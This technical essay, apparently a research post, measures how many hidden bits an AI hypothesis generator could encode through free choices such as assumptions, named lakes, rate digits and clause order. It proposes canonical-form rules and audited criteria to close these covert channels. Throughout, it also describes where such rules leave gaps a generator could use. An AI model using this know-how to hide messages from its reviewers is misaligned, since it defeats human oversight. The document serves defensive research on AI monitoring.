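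Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, considered an attacker who wants only part of the secret, such as a diagnosis and not the whole record. Because a system's designer may not know which part the attacker wants, they defined maximal leakage as the worst case over all of them. If maximal leakage is ℓ bits, reading the text multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing any feature of the secret by at most 2 to the power ℓ. Maximal leakage is never less than the mutual information, and it stays the same if the attacker may guess several times. For 3 bits the multiplier is 8, so a chance of one in 1,000 could rise to at most eight in 1,000. For 38.3 bits it is 350 billion, which gives almost no protection to any secret of ordinary size.

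No single measure of leakage describes every threat. Smith compared the first program with a second that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret. Both leak about 13 bits. An attacker with several guesses would prefer the second program, because it always narrows the secret to eight values. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, the attacker would prefer the first, because the attacker can tell when its output gives the secret away.

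Rare disclosures are also easy to overlook. Suppose a generator mentions sewage only when it has read the record of one particular patient among the 65,536. The mutual information is about 0.0003 bits and the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, but if the generator reads that patient's record, the receiver learns exactly whose it is. Issa and colleagues say their measure is for designers who can tolerate disclosures this improbable.

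### A ceiling from the length of a description

Counting versions requires a list of the choices, but a second approach requires only a limit on the length needed to describe the hypothesis.

Fix a public code that gives each possible meaning its own string of binary digits, with no string forming the start of another. There are only 2ᵐ strings of *m* digits, so, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains, no code can give short descriptions to more than a few meanings. The precise rule is the Kraft inequality. If the strings have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, then

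2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … ≤ 1

If every hypothesis the generator may write has a string of at most L digits, each term in the sum is at least 2^(−L), so there are at most 2^L hypotheses. The choice among them carries at most L bits. This limit applies to all features of the meaning together, including those nobody listed.

The limit has to apply to every hypothesis the generator is free to write. A short description of one hypothesis doesn't establish that limit, because the generator might have written a stranger one with a longer description. To guarantee a limit of L digits, a reviewer would have to reject any hypothesis whose string is longer than that.

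A language model can serve as the code. It gives a probability *p* to each successive token, which is a word or part of a word. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can then store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so predictable text takes little space. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1 bit per character for printed English, an estimate that goes back to Shannon. A 200-word hypothesis has roughly 1,200 characters with spaces, so L would be about 1,200 bits.

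Zhong and colleagues also measured 925 short stories with the model Llama-3.3-70B and found an average of 3.7 bits per token. At their figure of three to four characters per token, 200 words would take between 1,100 and 1,500 bits. The rate differs between genres, so stories are only a rough guide to scientific writing. The rate also depends on length. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the number of bits per character on ordinary web pages was still falling after about 10,000 characters, because earlier text helps to predict what follows. A short hypothesis has less earlier text to predict from, so it takes more bits per character than a long article.

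Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) provide a closer match in *Priced Guidance*, where they compressed summaries of the main ideas of 87 recent deep learning papers. A typical summary had about 1,250 characters, or close to 200 words. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 could encode the exact text in a median of 1,147 bits, while the ordinary compression program gzip needed 5,712. Both figures are valid ceilings, but the one from GLM 5.3 is tighter.

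An L of about 1,150 bits is 30 times the itemised count of 38.3. Much of the difference comes from wording, which a paraphraser can remove. A code for limiting a meaning-level channel needs to store only one wording of each meaning, which can be a short one. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, roughly halved the number of bits by asking a model to rewrite its answers succinctly before compressing them. The same saving would bring a 200-word hypothesis to about 600 bits. However, their rewrites could drop content as long as the answer remained useful. A rewrite of the lake hypothesis would have to keep every assumption, lake and digit, so the saving might be smaller.

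### What the itemised count leaves out

If every combination of the four listed choices is acceptable, the generator can send 38.3 bits through them, so the capacity is at least that much. It may be much higher, because the list starts from a fixed core claim and includes only the features that somebody thought of.

Suppose the generator also chooses which four of 12 suitable variables to name, such as water temperature or lake depth. This adds 9.0 bits. Choosing whether to describe the process at the level of the region, the single lake or the algal cell adds 1.6 bits. Choosing whether to state or omit each of five scope conditions, such as a restriction to shallow lakes, adds 5 bits, one per condition. If eight different explanations of the green water would be acceptable, each with as many versions as the phosphorus explanation, the choice among them adds 3 bits. The total is then 56.9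 bits, though this longer list may still be incomplete.

In the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues describe, the generator also chooses which statements to propose. If it proposes five of 50 relevant statements, the selection alone carries 21.0 bits, however accurate the estimator is.

Wen and colleagues provide some evidence on how many bits the core claim can carry. In their main experiment, a model that has not seen a paper writes multiple-choice questions to work out the paper's central idea, and assigns a probability to each answer in advance. A second model with access to the paper picks the right answer. An answer with probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits, so one with probability 0.30 counts as 1.74 bits. The attempt succeeds when a third model judges that the proposed idea has the same central object and defining mechanism as the paper.

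The median was 69.9 bits for Claude Fable 5.1, the best single model, and 102.4 bits for GLM 5.3. Combining three models lowered it to 55.8 bits. All three medians exceed 38.3 bits, although the judge ignored most details of the kind that make up the lake count.

These figures probably overstate the freedom of a generator that is answering a given question. Successful runs by Claude Opus 5 averaged 72.2 bits. Of these, 11.6 bits identified the field of research, which a user's question would normally settle. The largest share, 43.7 bits, went to keywords for concepts missing from the model's current draft of the idea. A question about green lakes would settle some of those concepts too, but it would leave open which mechanism the generator proposes, a choice to which the breakdown assigns zero bits. Wen and colleagues also describe their questioning procedure as likely far from optimal, so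 a better one might reach the same ideas with fewer bits.

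## How much of this freedom does the evidence remove?

A reviewer with data can reject the versions of the lake hypothesis that don't fit the data and prefer the simpler versions among the rest. How many of the 38.3 bits this removes depends mainly on whether the versions contradict one another.

### A limit for rival hypotheses

Suppose a reviewer accepts a hypothesis only if its posterior probability is at least *e*, and that the hypotheses exclude one another, so at most one of them is true. Their probabilities then cannot add up to more than 1. If *k* hypotheses pass, each contributes at least *e* to the total:

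*k* × *e* ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(H*ₖ*) ≤ 1

So *k* is at most 1/*e*, and the choice among the hypotheses carries at most log₂(1/*e*) bits. With *e* = 0.05, at most 20 hypotheses can pass, so the choice carries at most about 4.3 bits. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses the same reasoning to connect probabilities with code lengths. At most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most four can have 1/4 or more, and so on.

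The true number is often lower. If the phosphorus explanation of the green lakes has a posterior probability of 0.6, its rivals share the remaining 0.4, so at most eight of them can reach 0.05, however many the generator can invent. That makes at most nine acceptable explanations, or 3.2 bits.

This limit holds only if the probabilities are consistent. In Scientist AI, the estimator would supply them, and Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice it will never represent an exactly consistent distribution. If its probabilities for rival explanations added up to 2 instead of 1, up to 40 of them could pass, and the limit would rise to 5.3 bits.

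### Why auxiliary assumptions escape the limit

"Farm phosphorus drives the blooms" and "farm phosphorus drives the blooms, and sewage adds little" are not rivals. Both can be true, and the second implies the first. Adding an assumption A to a core claim lowers the probability only by the chance that A is false when the core is true:

P(core and A) = P(core) × P(A | core)

If each of the eight assumptions is independently 99% probable given the core, the version that states all of them has 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the core's probability. If the core's probability is 0.6, that version's is 0.55, and the other versions lie between 0.55 and 0.6. All 256 versions pass the threshold of 0.05, so the choice among them carries 8 bits, well above the 4.3-bit limit for rivals. Their probabilities can add up to about 148 only because the versions overlap.

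The versions overlap because one that leaves out the sewage assumption can be true whether or not that assumption is. If leaving out an assumption meant denying it, the 256 versions would be mutually exclusive, and their probabilities would add up to the core's 0.6. The version that includes all eight assumptions would still have a probability of 0.55, but every other version would have less than 0.006. Only one version would pass, so the choice would carry zero bits.

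A stricter threshold helps little. If a reviewer required every version to keep at least half the core's probability, a generator could still encode 68 bits with 68 optional assumptions, each 99% likely to be true. Doubtful assumptions can also pass a loose threshold. If each of the eight assumptions had only a 50% chance of being true, a version with up to three of them would still pass a threshold of 0.05. There are 93 such versions, enough for 6.5 bits.

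Other choices fall outside the limit for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues note that theories with overlapping claims, such as physics and chemistry, can coexist in one causal model of the world. Regional and cell-level accounts of the algal blooms can likewise both be correct. So can "these three lakes illustrate the effect" and the same statement about three other lakes.

### The problem of irrelevant conjunction

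Philosophers of science call a version of this difficulty the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking problem. On a simple account of evidence, an observation confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis logically implies it. If the phosphorus hypothesis implies that a certain lake will turn green, then so does the claim "the phosphorus hypothesis is true, and the mayor plays the cello". On this account, observing that the lake has turned green confirms the whole combined claim, including the irrelevant part about the mayor.

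Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, give a Bayesian reply. For a Bayesian, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if it raises H's probability. An added claim X is irrelevant if, once H is given, X makes no difference to how probable the evidence is. Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that evidence confirming H also confirms "H and X", but that on two of three common measures it confirms the combination less. One of these measures, *d*, is the posterior probability minus the prior probability, and for it the penalty is exact:

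*d*(H and X, E) = P(X | H) × *d*(H, E)

If the data raise the probability of the core from 0.2 to 0.6, the boost is 0.4. Attaching an assumption with a 99% chance of being true reduces the boost to 0.396, because the probability then rises from 0.198 to 0.594. Attaching a claim with a 10% chance of being true reduces the boost to 0.04. The third measure, the posterior divided by the prior, is 3 in all of these cases, so it does not penalize the additions.

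This reply explains why nobody should tack on wild claims, but a generator whose hypotheses must stay acceptable will tack on plausible ones, which carry only a tiny penalty. Critics also doubt that the reply settles the philosophical problem. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour complained that Bayesianism cannot properly explain why scientists disdain "de-Occamized" theories, which are padded with needless parts. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013), a blog post, agrees with Glymour that a smaller boost hardly solves the real problem.

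Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, found a further paradox in cases where the evidence counts against the hypothesis. For example, if new data cut the probability of the core from 0.6 to 0.2, *d* is −0.4. If the core is combined with an irrelevant assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and *d* is −0.2. A reviewer who ranked versions by how little the data lowered their probability would then prefer the one with the added assumption. Ranking them by posterior probability avoids this mistake, because adding an assumption can never raise the posterior.

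### Why a reviewer can't ban assumptions

According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, scientists can test a hypothesis only together with auxiliary assumptions. The hypothesis alone rarely predicts anything observable. For example, to predict from the phosphorus hypothesis that the lakes will clear once farms use less fertiliser, scientists must also assume that the mud on the lake beds is not still releasing phosphorus from earlier decades. If the lakes stay green, either the hypothesis or the assumption could be wrong, and logic alone does not settle which.

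Bayesians reply that probabilities can divide the blame for a failed prediction between the core and the mud assumption. Suppose the core starts with a probability of 0.9 and the mud assumption with 0.6, independently of each other. If both are true, the lakes must clear. Otherwise, they have some fixed chance of staying green. If the lakes stay green, the probability of the core falls only to 0.78, while that of the mud assumption falls to 0.13.

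The division depends on the starting probabilities and can end in a tie. If two assumptions played the same part in a failed prediction and were equally doubtful before it, they are equally doubtful afterwards. A generator that has to give up one of them can encode one bit in its choice.

Glymour's own approach was to combine the evidence with some of a theory's hypotheses to derive instances of its other hypotheses. This suggests that a reviewer could check which assumptions the derivation used. That test would include the mud assumption but not the mayor's cello. Many assumptions fall between these two, however. For example, the main calculation may not use a remark that summer temperatures were normal, but it could still be something a careful scientist would mention.

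### How many decimals do the data support?

Only one exact value of the rate can be correct, so the limit for rivals applies, but it is too strict to be useful here. Suppose 100 measurements put the rate at 0.31, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 0.05. Even the most probable four-decimal value then has a posterior probability of only about 0.0008, so a minimum of 0.05 would rule out all 10,000 values. The data also hardly distinguish between neighbouring values, favouring 0.3127 over 0.3128 by about one part in 10,000.

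The minimum description length principle offers a better way to decide how precise a number should be. Jorma Rissanen developed it from 1978 onwards, and Chris Wallace and colleagues had worked out a close relative, minimum message length, from 1968. In its simplest form, the principle chooses the hypothesis H that gives the shortest total description of the data D:

L(H) + L(D | H)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis. An extra decimal place always adds bits to the first term, so it reduces the total only if it improves the fit enough to save more bits than that in the second.

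A number estimated from *n* observations is typically best stated to a precision of about 1/√*n*. Asensio Ramos explains in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* that there is no sense in stating a value more finely than its standard error, which usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Stating a number between 0 and 1 to that precision takes log₂ √*n* bits, or half of log₂ *n*. According to *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation*, Rissanen proved in 1984 that, apart from special cases, no code can use fewer bits per parameter on average.

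The table shows how many of the 13.3 bits in the lake hypothesis's four-decimal rate the data would support.

| Observations | Bits supported | Bits unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 100,000,000 | 13.3 | 0 |

Each further decimal requires 100 times as many observations. With 100 observations, the data support roughly the first decimal. The generator can set the other three to any of 1,000 values, which can encode 10.0 bits.

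The rule leaves out a constant that depends on the problem, so these figures are approximate. In the example with a standard error of 0.05, a reviewer who accepted any rate within two standard errors of the estimate would allow about 2,000 values, or 11 bits. The data also don't stop a generator from printing the extra digits, so someone has to enforce the rounding.

### Many models that fit equally well

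Machine learning researchers can directly count how many models the same data can support. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set contains every model in a given class that scores within a chosen tolerance of the best one.

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, searched for such sets among decision trees, which predict by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Their score penalises wrong predictions and every leaf, or end point, of the tree, so it already favours simpler trees. They found more than a million near-optimal trees on each of two datasets, of 5,000 and 38,474 records. A choice among a million trees carries about 20 bits. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, report that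 the set may exceed 10¹² trees with only ten features and four levels of questions. A choice among that many would carry about 40 bits.

The data had nonetheless excluded nearly every model. Heile and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even large Rashomon sets make up only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of the models in their class. Excluding the rest removes about 130 bits of freedom, but the class is so large that a great many models can remain.

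Counts of trees may overstate the number of different scientific claims, because two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and make identical predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the number of near-optimal models, how much their predictions differ, and how much the features they rely on differ. The number of models still matters for a covert channel, because a receiver who sees the tree itself can read the order of its tests.

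Testing the models on fresh data may not reveal a single best model either. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared sets of 50 models, including image classifiers for breast ultrasound. Models that did well on one held-out set often did poorly on another, and the scores alone were not enough to identify a best one.

The evidence will leave less freedom in some fields than in others. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise and suggests that problems without noise may not have sets as large. Lake measurements are noisy, so a hypothesis about algal blooms probably has more near-equal rivals than one about planetary orbits. The same paper argues that a large Rashomon set tends to contain simpler models that are also accurate. There may be several of these, so a preference for simplicity may shorten the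 list without reducing it to one.

### What a preference for short theories does

Bengio and colleagues suggest starting Scientist AI from a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. Each extra bit of length roughly halves a theory's starting probability under such a prior. *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (2010) shows that the most probable theory is then the one with the minimum description length.

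If the sewage assumption takes 20 bits to state, a theory that includes it starts with about a millionth of the probability of the same theory without it. The two become equally probable only if the assumption makes the observed data about a million times more probable. A search for the single best theory would therefore drop every assumption that doesn't improve the fit, along with the hidden bit it could carry.

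This penalty applies when whole theories compete, but the estimator assigns probabilities to statements, and a statement can be true under many theories. Every theory that makes "the core and A" true also makes "the core" true, so adding A lowers the statement's probability only by the chance that A is false given the core. If A is 99% probable given the core, the reduction is 1%, whether A takes 20 bits to state or 200. Sober makes the underlying point about causes in *Parsimony*: a theory that postulates two independent causes is less probable than one that postulates only the first and does not mention the second. The shorter statement is more probable, but by a margin too small to exclude the longer one.

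A reviewer could still insist on the shortest adequate version, but that rule doesn't come from the evidence, and applying it requires an agreed language for measuring length. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that different codes for hypotheses favour different hypotheses. It presents the preference for simplicity as a strategy for learning from limited data, without claiming that simple theories are more likely to be true. The rule also wouldn't determine which three lakes to name, because any three names take about the same space.

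### The lake hypothesis after the data

Suppose the reviewer now has 100 measurements of the rate, along with records of sewage, weather and lake-bed mud. The phosphorus hypothesis accounts for the measurements only if sewage adds little and the mud releases little, so every acceptable version must state those two assumptions. The weather records contradict two others, that summer temperatures stayed within their usual range and that rainfall was average, so no acceptable version can state them. The remaining four are probable but unimportant, so an acceptable version can include or omit any of them.

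| Free choice | Bits before the data | Bits after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 8 | 4 |
| Named lakes | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Rate | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Order of clauses | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Total | 38.3 | 31.0 |

The number of acceptable versions has fallen from 350 billion to 2.2 billion, a loss of 7.3 bits. With 10,000 measurements, 27.7 bits would remain. Even with enough measurements to support all four decimals of the rate, 21.1 bits would remain, and more than 17 of those would come from the choice of lakes and the order of the clauses.

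## Can a fixed rule take the choice away?

A reviewer can remove the choices that the data leave open with a fixed public rule, which selects one version out of all the acceptable ones. The selected version is called the canonical form. If X is the version the generator proposes and κ is the rule, the receiver sees only κ(X), so

I(M; κ(X)) ≤ H(κ(X)) ≤ log₂ (number of possible canonical forms)

If every acceptable version of a hypothesis leads to the same form, the choice of version can carry at most log₂ 1 = 0 bits, whatever code the generator and receiver share. Lampson's masking rule for bills worked the same way, because the customer determined everything in the bill.

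Computer systems already use canonical forms for data. JSON, a common format for exchanging records between programs, allows the entries in a record to appear in any order. The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* sorts the entries and prescribes how to write basic values such as numbers. Two programs with the same data then produce the same text, so cryptographic checks on it agree. The scheme standardises only how data is written. A canonical form for hypotheses also has to choose between versions that make different claims, which can make the result less useful to an honest reader.

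### A rule for each free choice

Sorting the clauses removes the 6.9 bits that their order can carry. Alphabetical order would be a poor rule, because the generator could move a clause by rewording its opening, for example from "phosphorus from farms" to "farm phosphorus". A fixed order of topics, such as cause, mechanism, rate, conditions and examples, is safer, but it makes some explanations harder to follow. The explanation would always have to start with the fields, even where a good teacher might start with one green lake and work back to them.

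The rule gives the rate only to the precision that the data justify, which is one decimal place for 100 measurements. It has to calculate the rate from the measurements and then round it, because rounding a figure supplied by the generator would still leave the generator some choice. If the estimate is 0.31 with a standard error of 0.05, a generator allowed to report any rate within two standard errors of the estimate could make the rounded rate 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and so send 1.58 bits. Rounding to one decimal place can move the rate by up to 0.05, as much as the standard error, which is a problem for anyone who wants to combine it with other results.

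A fixed rule can select the three lakes with the longest series of measurements in a public register, with ties broken alphabetically. The reviewer has to set this criterion in advance, because a generator that could pick from eight reasonable criteria that select different lakes would regain 3 bits. The rule may also select dull examples. A reader would learn more from a small lake that cleared after the neighbouring farm closed than from a large, well-monitored one, but the small lake might have only a short record.

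Assumptions need a pruning test, in which the reviewer fixes a list of candidate assumptions, a list of predictions and a tolerance, then drops any assumption whose removal changes no prediction by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the reviewer drops the assumption that fish stocks were stable if removing it only changes the probability of a bloom next summer from 0.700 to 0.698. The assumption about lake-bed mud stays if removing it changes the probability that the lakes will clear from 0.8 to 0.5. Ten removals that each shift a prediction by 0.009 could shift it by 0.09 in total, so it is better to compare each shortened version with the full one than with the version just before it.

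The order of testing matters too. One assumption might be that the water in each lake is well mixed, and another that phosphorus levels are the same at every depth. Either alone justifies using surface samples, so the test can drop whichever it reaches first but must then keep the other. Liberatore's *Redundancy in Logic I* studies this problem for clauses in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A set of clauses can have several pruned versions equivalent to the original, and *n* independent pairs like the one above give 2ⁿ of them. A generator that controlled the order of testing could encode one bit per pair, so the public rule must fix the order.

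Pruning can also remove information useful to the reader. Liberatore notes that a redundant clause may mark something the writer considered important, or reveal a mistake in combining sources. A reader of a pruned lake hypothesis cannot tell whether its author found fish stocks irrelevant or never considered them.

With 100 measurements, 31.0 bits remained in the lake hypothesis, including those from four optional assumptions. Suppose the pruning test drops two of these assumptions but is inconclusive for the other two because the estimated changes are too close to the tolerance. If the generator is allowed to choose whether to include those two, its choices can still carry 2 bits.

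| Free choice | Rule | Bits before the rule | Bits after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Drop those that predictions do not need | 4 | 2 |
| Named lakes | Take the longest records in a public register | 10.2 | 0 |
| Rate | Calculate it and keep the supported digits | 10.0 | 0 |
| Order of clauses | Follow a fixed order of topics | 6.9 | 0 |
| Total | | 31.0 | 2 |

The rules have cut 2.2 billion acceptable versions to four. The generator would now need 17 hypotheses instead of two to single out one person among 8 billion. A default for unsettled assumptions could remove the last 2 bits, but leaving them all out might drop one that matters, and including them all might clutter the hypothesis. The reviewer could instead let a trusted random source decide.

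### An oracle with several correct answers

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the most developed rule of this kind, for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. The difficulty is that an oracle's answer can change the outcome it predicts. For example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, money and effort dwindle, and 0.1 turns out to be correct. Announcing 0.9 would likewise make 0.9 correct, and announcing 0.8 would make 0.8 correct, though only precariously. If the oracle declines to answer, the probability of success is 0.4.

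If the oracle could choose among the three self-consistent answers, it could send up to 1.58 bits of information and influence the company's future. Asking it what would happen if nobody read the answer avoids this problem, but Heitzig objects that the founder does read it, so the answer would describe the wrong situation. He proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion.

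Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C. An obvious requirement is that f(C) should belong to C. This is too weak, because {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy it and neither contains the other, so there is no smallest solution to select. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also satisfies it and is useless. Heitzig therefore requires that

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

A reader may narrow the announced set C to any subset C′ and act on C′. The requirement means that the resulting probability is still in C, and that every probability in C could arise this way.

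If F(C) denotes the right-hand side, a solution is a fixed point of F, meaning a set that F leaves unchanged. Enlarging C adds parts to consider, so F(C) can grow but never shrink, which makes F an isotone operator. The sets of probabilities, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice, which means that any collection of them has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an isotone operator on a complete lattice has a least fixed point, which here is a solution contained in all the others. The oracle reports this least fixed point.

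A program can build the answer starting from the empty set, which stands for declining to answer. Since f(∅) is 0.4, the first step gives {0.4}. Announcing 0.4 would make the probability about 0.31, so the next step adds 0.31, and further steps add lower values that approach 0.1. In Heitzig's detailed version of the example, the answer contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. The process never reaches 0.8 or 0.9 because it starts below the 0.8 threshold and moves down.

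Reporting only intervals gives a tidier answer. The interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent value that repeated questioning would reach, provided that announcing a higher value never lowers the outcome and that announcing a range never produces a reaction outside those to the individual values in it. Here the interval would be 0.1 to 0.4, although the detailed example doesn't meet the condition on ranges. Rounding the ends outwards to a fixed number of decimals guarantees that the calculation finishes, and the rounded interval is never narrower than the exact one.

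Designers still choose which kinds of set to allow and whether to replace the least fixed point with an "even-handed" one, which must include every self-consistent single answer. In the example, the even-handed fixed point runs from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision between saying as little as possible and treating all the self-consistent answers alike. Under either rule, the oracle has nothing to choose as long as the designers decide before it sees the question.

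### Adapting the idea to hypotheses

Publishing a hypothesis about phosphorus does not affect whether lakes turn green, so for a question like this f is constant and Heitzig's construction returns the ordinary single probability. The generator's freedom comes instead from the many acceptable things it could say, so hypotheses would need a different operator, applied to a public list of statements.

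One candidate collects whatever the core claim depends on. For any set S of statements from the list, let

F(S) = {core claim} ∪ {every statement that some member of S requires}

Adding statements to S never removes a requirement, so F is isotone and has a least fixed point. Applying F to the empty set gives the phosphorus claim. Applying it again adds the assumptions that sewage contributes little phosphorus and that the mud releases little. If those two assumptions require nothing further, the process stops, and the canonical hypothesis has three statements. A larger fixed point could also include two optional remarks that require only each other, but the least fixed point excludes them.

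The operator works only if each statement has one definite list of requirements. If the core needs either the assumption about mixing or the one about depth, there are two minimal sets and no single least set, just as {0.1} and {0.9} were rival solutions for the oracle. Heitzig's approach suggests reporting both alternatives instead of choosing. This makes the hypothesis slightly longer, but the generator can no longer use the choice to send a bit. The system could go further and publish the whole set of acceptable versions. Nobody could read 2.2 billion hypotheses, but a single sentence could describe some of the variation, for example by stating the core claim and listing four optional assumptions.

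### What unique signatures add

Simmons's prisoners hid messages in the digits that authenticated their letters. Digital signatures, the strings that prove who approved an electronic message, can also carry hidden information if one message has several valid signatures. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi show in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (2015) that in many schemes even one random bit per signature lets a tampered signing program leak the secret key over time.

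They also prove that unique signatures prevent this. In such a scheme, each message has only one valid signature under a given key. The honest program produces a valid signature. If the tampered program's signature is also valid, it must be the same string, so it cannot carry anything extra. The full theorem allows for rare failures. If *n* tampered programs each sign *q* messages, the chance that any signature differs from the honest one is at most

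*qn* × (ν_c + ν_v + ν_u)

The three terms are the chances that an honest signature fails the check, that a tampered one fails it, and that a message has more than one valid signature. If each is one in a trillion, the chance that any of a million signatures from one program differs from the honest one is three in a million.

Allowing only one valid output is a stronger safeguard than instructing a program to behave predictably. A signing program might be supposed to derive its random number from the message by a formula, but if other signatures would also pass the check, the recipient cannot tell whether it used the formula. Likewise, telling a generator to name the lakes with the longest records closes the channel only if somebody outside the generator applies the rule or checks the result.

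The check has to cover every output. Ateniese and colleagues discuss programs that behave correctly except when they receive one secret trigger message. Tests on random messages would almost certainly miss such a program, and the theorem covers it only if its signature on the trigger is also valid. A reviewer who checks one hypothesis in 100 could similarly miss a rare bad output.

Rejecting hypotheses that break the rules can also leak information. If the generator can break a rule on purpose, a receiver who sees which hypotheses the reviewer rejects gets up to one bit from each decision. In a related result, Ateniese and colleagues prove that a filter that cleans up signatures from an arbitrarily tampered program must be able to shut down permanently to keep the signatures both usable and secure. For hypotheses, it is simpler to have a trusted program rewrite each one into canonical form,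 so that breaking a rule has no visible effect.

### When are two hypotheses equivalent?

An ideal canonical form would give two hypotheses the same form exactly when they are equivalent. No program can compute such a form for a sufficiently rich language. Bengio and colleagues allow the causal theories in Scientist AI to include computer code of unrestricted length. For any program P, we can write a second program that prints 0 at every step until P halts and 1 from then on. If P never halts, and only then, the second program is equivalent to one that always prints 0. A program that computed the ideal canonical form could therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

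A workable rule must either give some equivalent hypotheses different forms, which leaves the generator a choice between them, or give some different hypotheses the same form, which hides a distinction that may matter to the reader. Someone whose main aim is to limit the channel can accept more cases where different hypotheses share a form, as the pruning test already does by ignoring differences below the tolerance.

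Exact pruning can be slow even in propositional logic. Liberatore shows that testing whether the other clauses imply a given clause is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations, and each extra variable doubles that number, although good solvers often avoid checking most of them. Researchers believe it is even harder to decide whether any pruned version is below a given length.

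These results favour pruning in a fixed order over searching for the shortest version. If the other clauses do not imply a clause, they still will not imply it after some of them are removed, so one pass that tests each clause once is enough. With probabilities and a tolerance, one pass is no longer guaranteed to be enough, because an assumption may matter only in combination with one that the test later drops. The public rule must then also set the number of passes.

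Restricting the language makes it much faster to test whether one clause follows from the rest. *Redundancy in Logic II* studies two restricted forms of propositional logic in which a program can do this quickly. One allows at most two terms in a clause, and the other, Horn logic, essentially allows only rules such as "if A and B, then C". The order of testing still has to be fixed, because different orders can give different results. Liberatore's simplest example of a set with two pruned versions uses only two-term clauses. The restrictions also limit what a hypothesis can express. For example, a Horn clause cannot directly state that the blooms come from either farms or sewage.

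### What the generator can still influence

A rule removes the generator's choices only if the generator does not control the rule's inputs. Suppose the rule picks the three lakes with the longest records from a list of suitable lakes that the generator supplies. The generator can make the rule select any three lakes by leaving others off the list, which restores all 10.2 bits. Using a public register of lakes would prevent this. For assumptions, the equivalent would be a standard list for each field, which would miss new assumptions.

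In Scientist AI, the estimator could supply the probabilities for the pruning test independently of the generator. The test would have to use the estimator's direct predictions, because when the estimator averages over sets of statements that the generator proposed, the generator's choices affect the result.

The tolerance is another choice, and whoever sets it decides how much detail survives. Fixing it in advance takes that decision from the generator, but the generator may still control whether an assumption is kept. If "sewage adds under 5% of the phosphorus" changes a prediction by 0.012 and "sewage adds under 10%" changes it by 0.008, a tolerance of 0.01 keeps the first assumption and drops the second. The generator can send a bit through the pruning test by choosing between them. A public list that fixes the exact content of each assumption would prevent this.

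The rules also apply only after the core claim has been chosen. In the signature scheme, the user supplies the message and the program only signs it, but here the generator chooses the core claim. If nine explanations of the green lakes were acceptable and the rules left four versions of each, 36 hypotheses would remain, and the choice among them would carry 5.2 bits. A further rule could select the explanation with the highest posterior probability, but only from explanations that somebody had proposed. The generator could withhold the best one, and the user has no independent list of good new explanations to compare against.

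### The requirement for audited criteria

Bengio and colleagues already require fixed, explicit, audited criteria for every selection that Scientist AI's scaffold makes outside the estimator. This covers the decision to release an answer and the choice between several self-consistent answers. Acceptable criteria include calibration (how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and the estimator's own predictions of harm.

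An explicit criterion may not select a single answer. For example, "Release any well-calibrated candidate" is easy to audit but may leave thousands of candidates, so limiting a covert channel also requires a rule for breaking ties. The requirement for an explicit criterion applies to what the scaffold selects. It does not clearly cover which statements the generator proposes, because Bengio and colleagues treat those proposals as part of making a prediction. The scaffold could extend the protection to these statements by putting them into canonical form before releasing them.

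Heitzig offers the least fixed point as a criterion for choosing between self-consistent answers, but notes that his rule gives a set, while the scaffold releases one output. The rule can also conflict with the preference for less harm. In the start-up example, it leads to a pessimistic report because the baseline happens to be 0.4. A scaffold that counted the company's failure as a harm would announce 0.9, which would also prove correct. It would make that choice openly, but anything that could influence its harm estimates could then influence its answer.

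## What do random selection, rounding and noise achieve?

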